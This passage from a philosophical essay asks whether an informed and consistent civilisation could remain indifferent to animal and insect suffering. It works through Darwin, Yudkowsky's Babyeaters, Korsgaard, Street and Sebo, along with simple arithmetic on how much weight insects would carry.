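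Williams did not think liberals should therefore lose confidence. He suggested that people who worry that their values have a history may be wishing for values without one, which nobody has. But he thought some histories should worry people. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he discussed a test from critical theory, on which a belief is suspect if people hold it only because of the power it helps to justify. For example, if a slave accepts slavery because his master has taught him to, his acceptance is not good evidence that slavery is fair.

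That test counts against indifference to animals at least as much as against concern for them. The students who expected to eat beef or lamb lowered their opinion of the animal's mind without any new evidence about it. If the history of a belief can ever discredit it, a belief that people adopt because they are about to benefit from it is a good candidate. Concern for animals can also have suspect causes, such as a wish to look kind, but a Jain who pays to feed a lame ox benefits less from his belief than a diner does from believing that cattle have limited minds.

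The contingency of moral views also doesn't favor indifference to animals over concern for them. A man who grew up on a Texas cattle ranch would probably have been a vegetarian if Jains in Gujarat had raised him, and a Jain vegetarian from Gujarat might have eaten steak if he had grown up in Texas. If this is a reason for the vegetarian to be less sure that cattle matter, it is an equally good reason for the rancher to be less sure that they don't.

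## Whether an informed and consistent civilisation could remain indifferent

The rancher and the Jain both got their views from their upbringing, but one of them might change their mind if both learned more and reasoned better. If careful thought always led to concern for cattle, it would matter less that few societies have shown that concern so far. The strongest version of the counterview is therefore about a civilisation that has nothing left to learn.

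In this hypothetical civilisation, machines that feel nothing do all the work. Its scientists know everything about oxen, including how a sore neck feels to the ox. Its philosophers have searched its values for contradictions and found none, yet it gives no weight to the suffering of outsiders. David Hume explained in 1739 why such a civilisation might be possible. He thought that people can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot work out what to want by reason alone. On his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not making an error of reasoning.

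The strongest form of the claim is that knowledge and consistency are enough to make any society care about all sentient life. One coherent example of an informed, consistent society that remained indifferent would refute it, but would barely weaken the claim that most societies would come to care. Similarly, the philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Such a man is possible, but that hardly affects predictions about how most people will spend their free time.

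Someone might know what an ox feels and still not care, though a defender of the strongest form might say that nobody could really know it without caring. Suppose the civilisation has a device that lets a person feel exactly what an ox feels. Anyone who used it would want the pain to stop while it lasted. Afterwards they might want to help the ox, or they might just never use the device again. A skilled torturer also knows a good deal about what his victims feel, and uses that knowledge to hurt them more.

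### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin thought that any clever social animal would develop a conscience, but that its demands could vary. In *The Descent of Man*, he wrote that if people lived in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do get rid of the drones in autumn, who would otherwise eat honey that the hive needs for the winter.

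Darwin explained conscience as a comparison between lasting instincts and passing ones. A thinking bee who spared her brother out of a moment's fondness would feel remorse when she remembered it later, because the fondness would have faded while her instinct to protect the hive remained. Darwin also repeated a Western Australian magistrate's account of an Aboriginal man who had lost his wife to disease and believed he had a duty to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison, and he stayed for months, growing thin and unable to rest. He then disappeared for over a year and came back in excellent health, reportedly having killed someone. This is a colonial official's second-hand story, so it is poor evidence about Aboriginal customs, but it illustrates how a person could feel bound by conscience to harm an outsider.

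The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted it, because he believed that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Sidgwick's prediction has held up fairly well for humans, who now mostly limit their families with contraception. A superior bee with plenty of stored sugar could likewise feed her brothers through the winter. But she might still think it her duty to kill them, because the old instinct and the other bees' disapproval could outlast the shortage.

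The example shows that clever animals with different instincts could have very different consciences, but not that the bees' conscience would survive unlimited reflection, which Sidgwick questioned.

### The Babyeaters

In his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a species that gets a substitute for killing and refuses to use it. He wrote the story partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what morality is. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, human explorers meet crystalline creatures who eat their own children. A parent might have a hundred young, far more than the tribe could feed, so the adults ate nearly all of them and punished anyone who hid a child. The species' sense of honour and friendship evolved from the emotions that enforced this custom, and its word for "good" literally means eating children.

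The children can talk by the time the adults eat them, and they protest and scream. Their parents love them, and think it noble to overcome that love.

Once the Babyeaters (the humans' name for them) had developed advanced technology, they could have altered themselves to have only one child each. This would have removed the need for the killing, as a tractor removes the need for oxen, but by then they valued the killing for its own sake. If premise 3 held for every intelligent species, they would have come to condemn the killing.

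The Babyeaters are good at reasoning. They understand probability, and they all accept the scientific method. In their last war, those who used science killed everyone who did not. When one member of the human crew wonders about persuading them that they are wrong, another replies that he does not think it works that way. The novelist Peter Watts remarked in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew have more trouble than one might expect saying why eating babies is wrong.

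However, the Babyeaters may not be fully informed. In some of their science fiction, wise aliens explain that no species can evolve cooperation without eating its young. The arrival of the humans disproves this, so a Babyeater who had accepted the custom for that reason might reconsider. Nearly all the aliens in their fiction eat babies too, because their writers expect other intelligent species to share their morality, much as some human writers do.

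A story is also weak evidence that such a society could exist, since an author can make characters ignore any argument. Yudkowsky told a sceptical reader that he had needed baby-eating aliens and then invented the biology to explain them. Even in the story, the Babyeaters care about their victims but think something else matters more, so they are not indifferent to suffering.

### Servants kept for status

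A more ordinary society makes a better test. Suppose that machines cook, clean and build everything, and that machine servants are so cheap that owning one impresses nobody. A few hundred prominent families therefore keep living servants from abroad, who are homesick and often humiliated. The families know this and take no pleasure in it. They don't care how the servants feel, and would be just as happy with contented ones who were equally impressive and no more trouble.

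The wish to display wealth is a realistic motive for keeping living servants. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that rich households kept idle footmen to show that they could afford them, and Victorian employers paid tall footmen more than short ones. Better machines would not weaken this motive, because living servants would stand out more as machine servants became cheaper.

Growing wealth might be expected to help. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the argument that rich people run out of things worth buying for themselves and spend the rest on others. Suppose that someone with wealth *W* spends *s* on herself and gives away the rest, and that her satisfaction is

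ln *s* + *a*(*W* − *s*),

where *a* is how much she cares about each unit that she gives away. The logarithm, ln *s*, means that each extra unit she spends on herself adds less than the one before. Her satisfaction is highest when *s* = 1/*a*. If *a* is 0.001, she keeps everything until she has 1,000 units and gives away everything above that. With a million units she would give away 99.9%, although she cares very little.

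Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has some force, but point out that selfish desires need not level off. People who want more than their rivals have can keep spending forever, and status servants serve that desire. Under the formula, people also give nothing away if *a* is zero. The essay estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5%, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They may become more generous as they get richer, but they still have other uses for their money.

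Status is also relative, so if every family freed its servants on the same day, the ranking would hardly change. Society as a whole would lose almost nothing by banning the practice, and even a tiny concern for the servants would justify a ban. If the society still allows it, either it is practically indifferent to the servants or its grandest families are too powerful to overrule.

A minority who did care could offer to buy the servants' freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of bargain moral trade and give the example of paying to set a caged bird free. But the families might take the money and hire replacements, and a higher price would make keeping the remaining servants even more impressive.

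The families can be consistent in the same way as a slave-owner who accepts that every people is entitled to enslave foreigners. If a stronger society enslaved the families, they would fight it, but they would not have to claim that it had wronged them.

### Whether indifference is imprudent

The online essay *Alien Axiology* argues that the families' policy is foolish even on selfish grounds. If an intelligent species exploits weaker ones, it gives a stronger species no reason to treat it better. In an infinite universe there is always a stronger one, so the essay predicts that intelligent species everywhere will settle on cooperation.

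This might persuade the families if they thought that powerful strangers were watching and would treat them the way the families treat their servants. But strangers might have other standards. Some Babyeater fiction describes aliens who do not eat their children as monsters to exterminate, so a species that became merciful to impress visitors could provoke them instead. The essay also limits its argument to dealings between highly intelligent species, and sets aside the many species that people have driven extinct, mostly by accident. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to treat an ox well, and a society that freed its servants out of fear would still not value them for their own sake.

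### Korsgaard's argument from what people already value

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that people who ignore animals are being inconsistent. She works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who believed that people have duties only to rational beings. On Kant's view, a man who shoots his faithful old dog does not wrong the dog, though he may make himself crueller to people. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that Kant's own principles lead further than he thought. Roughly, her argument is:

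1. When a woman gets her toothache treated, she regards the relief as worth having, and as something that other people have reason to respect.
2. Her only ground for this is that relief is good for her.
3. So she is committed to thinking that what is good for a being like her, for whom things can go well or badly, is worth caring about.
4. Things can go well or badly for an ox too.
5. So she must count what is good for the ox.

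Kant would say that the woman matters because she can reason. Korsgaard answers that a toothache is bad for the woman as an animal that feels pain, not as a reasoner, and the ox is an animal that feels pain too.

The grand families could reject the first step. They could say that relief from toothache is good *for them* and that they intend to get it, but that they never claimed anyone else had reason to care. Korsgaard thinks that reasons cannot be private in this way, but many philosophers find this the least convincing part of her work. The families' position would also be awkward to live by. They presumably expect a neighbour to fetch the dentist, and would resent it if he refused, so they do think that their pain gives some people a reason to help. They would have to say that it does so only because those people belong to the same society, which is arbitrary but can still be consistent.

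The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about the standards that supposedly come with being a rational agent, since someone could choose to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but does not accept those standards. This civilisation can't easily use that reply, because it is supposed to be consistent. If Korsgaard is right, it cannot exist as described, because its philosophers have missed a contradiction, but if she is wrong about the first step, her argument does not show that its indifference is inconsistent.

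### Huemer on convergence as evidence of moral truth

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, and one of those claims is that suffering is bad, the families are mistaken even if their values are entirely consistent.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the spread of liberal values is evidence for moral realism. He thinks the change has been too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and too consistent across issues such as slavery, torture and conquest to be an accident. He proposes that liberal values are correct and that people can gradually come to see this. On his account, a few reformers recognise their society's prejudices first, and others follow because they can partly recognise them too.

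Jeroen Hopster, who led the study of pistols and the pill, replied in 2020 that the same history is easier to explain without moral truths. He cites familiar causes, such as similar economies and the need to cooperate with other countries. He adds that societies teach their values to the young and to each other, that they have learned from disasters such as the world wars, and that people remove inconsistencies they notice in their own views. These causes are all known to exist, but nobody has explained how a moral truth could affect what people believe.

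Hopster's explanation also seems to fit the record on animals better. The causes he lists mostly help people who can trade, argue or fight back. Huemer thinks it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, so by his own standard the world's behaviour, at least, has been moving away from the truth on one of its largest moral questions. He could reply that prejudice is strongest where people benefit from it and that they will accept the truth later. That is possible, but some Indians recognised this truth about 2,500 years ago and most of the world still ignores it, so it does not seem to influence people much.

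### Street on evolution and coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, presents realists with a dilemma in a 2006 paper. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as helping their own children before strangers. If evolution had no connection with the moral truth, it could have led people to the right values only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that evolution favoured people who could see the truth, they need to explain why seeing it would help anyone survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that these values made people behave in ways that led them to have more children, whether or not the values were right.

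Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have tried to use this argument in animals' favour. They accept that evolution casts doubt on the belief that one's own family or species matters most. But evolution would hardly have favoured the belief that everyone's suffering matters equally, so they think reason is a better explanation for it. However, impartial concern could also be a by-product of sympathy and a liking for general rules, which evolution could have favoured for other reasons.

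In a 2009 paper, Street discussed people whose strange values are perfectly consistent, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. Her main example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this man was obviously irrational. Street argues that he seems irrational because readers picture a normal person who will bitterly regret his choice. If they imagine someone whose whole psychology fits the preference, he seems more like an alien than someone who has made a mistake. She says much the same about a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer. He is horrifying, and other people have good reason to stop him, but on her view he has not overlooked any fact about what he should do.

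Street reassures her readers that real people are almost never like this. That is true of the man who ignores Tuesdays but not of the grand families, because indifference to outsiders has been common throughout history.

But people's indifference to animals is rarely consistent. Many would be outraged if someone kept a dog the way farmers keep pigs. In the experiments with beef and apples, people rated an animal's mental capacities lower when they expected to eat it. They would have no need to do this if its suffering did not matter to them at all. A fully informed society could not underrate animals' minds in this way. It might start to care, or it might accept the facts and carry on as before. No experiment has followed people through that much reflection, so nobody knows which response would be more common.

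### What ideal reflection could achieve

Parfit hoped that people would mostly agree about morality if they knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully and were free of distorting influences. If the families' loyalty to their own members counts as a distorting influence, his prediction is close to true by definition. Otherwise, the families may be a counterexample.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people should not rely on such agreement whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, informed people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct morality may seem strange to them and require things they do not want to do. Some philosophers think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the truth will require sacrifices have a reason not to find out. Others think that a person can believe an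 act is wrong and not care, in which case a whole society could learn the truth and ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the two possibilities with people who dislike being told that they should give to charity and people who agree that they should but still don't.

If realism is false, there is no independent truth for people to converge on. Someone might still say that the right values for a person are those she would hold after ideal reflection, but people would have to choose how to reflect. They might disagree about how much to trust their first reactions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to move from their starting views. The essay compares them to people who start walking from the same place. If two people walk in directions five degrees apart, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people agree today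 partly because they have not reflected for very long.

Advice from superintelligent machines would not necessarily lead people to agree. A ruler could ask such a machine how to achieve his aims and never ask whether they were good, just as politicians usually pick advisers who share their views. Even someone who asked might reject the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who suspects that after years of ethical reflection he would no longer spend money on a birthday present for his partner, but who would probably buy it anyway.

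Their argument is less damaging to concern for animals than it first appears. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which could require agreement on exactly which experiences are best and how to produce them. The claim about sentient life requires only that people give suffering some weight, which they could do while disagreeing about the best experiences. But the grand families start by giving outsiders no weight, and if realism is false, it is hard to say what in their reflection would have to change that.

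### The cost of counting every insect

A society that did care might still stop short of including all sentient life once it saw what it would have to give up. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) combines the common ethical view that a being deserves concern in proportion to how much pleasure and pain it can feel with the scientific possibility that insects can feel at least a millionth as much as a person. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would deserve far more concern than all of humanity.

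The result depends on two uncertain numbers, the chance that insects are sentient and how much each can feel if it is. For a human population of 8 billion, the arithmetic is:

| Chance that insects are sentient | What an insect can feel, compared with a person | Total weight of insects, with humanity as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One millionth | 1,250 |
| 30% | One millionth | 375 |
| 30% | One billionth | 0.4 |

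Insects outweigh people if the product of the first two numbers is more than about one in 1.3 billion. Nobody can measure what an insect feels accurately enough to tell whether the product is that large.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed three books that they think come close to radical conclusions and then retreat. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch says people should take proportionate precautions to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to any being with a realistic chance of sentience. He would let panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. The reviewers point out that no such panel would demolish London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year. If each species had seats according to its numbers, its chance of sentience and how much it can feel, insects might have a hundred seats for every human seat. An impartial visitor from another planet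 might reach conclusions that no human panel would.

Jeff Sebo goes further in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He argues that any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering deserves some consideration, and that people should eventually put other species first if they can do so sustainably. The reviewers test such views with a runaway trolley that will kill either a human stranger or two ants. If all beings that matter have equal weight, it seems the trolley should hit the stranger. The reviewers also think Sebo's practical advice is too mild for his principles. If insects matter as much as he suggests they might, they argue, asking people to put themselves first a little less often is like asking a murderous slave-owner to beat his slaves slightly less.

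In the third book, *Animals, Robots, Gods*, the anthropologist Webb Keane describes how differently cultures treat animals, machines and gods, and is wary of reformers who interfere. The reviewers reply that a culture can thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for some of the beings in it. The grand families' society would be an example.

The reviewers say that some widely held principles seem to imply that people should sacrifice themselves for insects. They do not endorse this conclusion, and they say that readers may prefer to give up the principles.

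One principle the society could give up is that enough small harms always outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. A society that reasoned this way could count every insect for its own sake and still save the stranger from the trolley. It would have to explain why numbers matter in other cases, such as when it can save either one person or five, but that is a problem for human ethics too.

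If some machines turn out to be sentient, they could make the total larger still, because people can copy a program much faster than insects breed. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be disastrous. It argues that these systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, they would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood. This argument gives no reason to disregard an insect that feels pain.

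### Sebo's reply

Sebo discussed the insect problem in an interview with Sigal Samuel of Vox, reposted as *the rebugnant conclusion* (2026). The title is his pun on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge number of lives barely worth living could be better than a small number of excellent ones. Sebo estimates a 20% to 40% chance that insects are sentient. Samuel objected that people cannot be expected to care more about insects than about themselves, because the drive to survive is part of human nature.

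Sebo compares insects with foreigners and future generations, whose combined interests outweigh those of any one country today. Most people still think that a country may put its own citizens first to some extent. He thinks that humanity may do the same among species, because people know much more about helping each other and are more willing to do it. He also says that every major ethical theory has implausible results somewhere, and that it would be surprising if the interests of 8 billion members of one species outweighed those of quintillions of animals from millions of others.

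His comparison with foreigners explains why people need not give up everything at once, but it sets no limit on what they may owe later. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, says that people may have a right to put humanity first for now but must increase their capacity for altruism. Better tools would increase that capacity, so on his view a richer society owes more. A society that foresaw this might refuse to take the first steps, or might persuade itself that insects feel nothing, as people persuade themselves about cows they are about to eat.

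Such a civilisation might also find that the first steps take little effort or money. Sebo moves single insects out of his flat when he can. When he has to kill one, he crushes it instead of using poison, and he would like somebody to develop insecticides that cause less suffering. A farmer who followed his example could still protect his grain from mice, but would pay a little more for a trap that killed them quickly.
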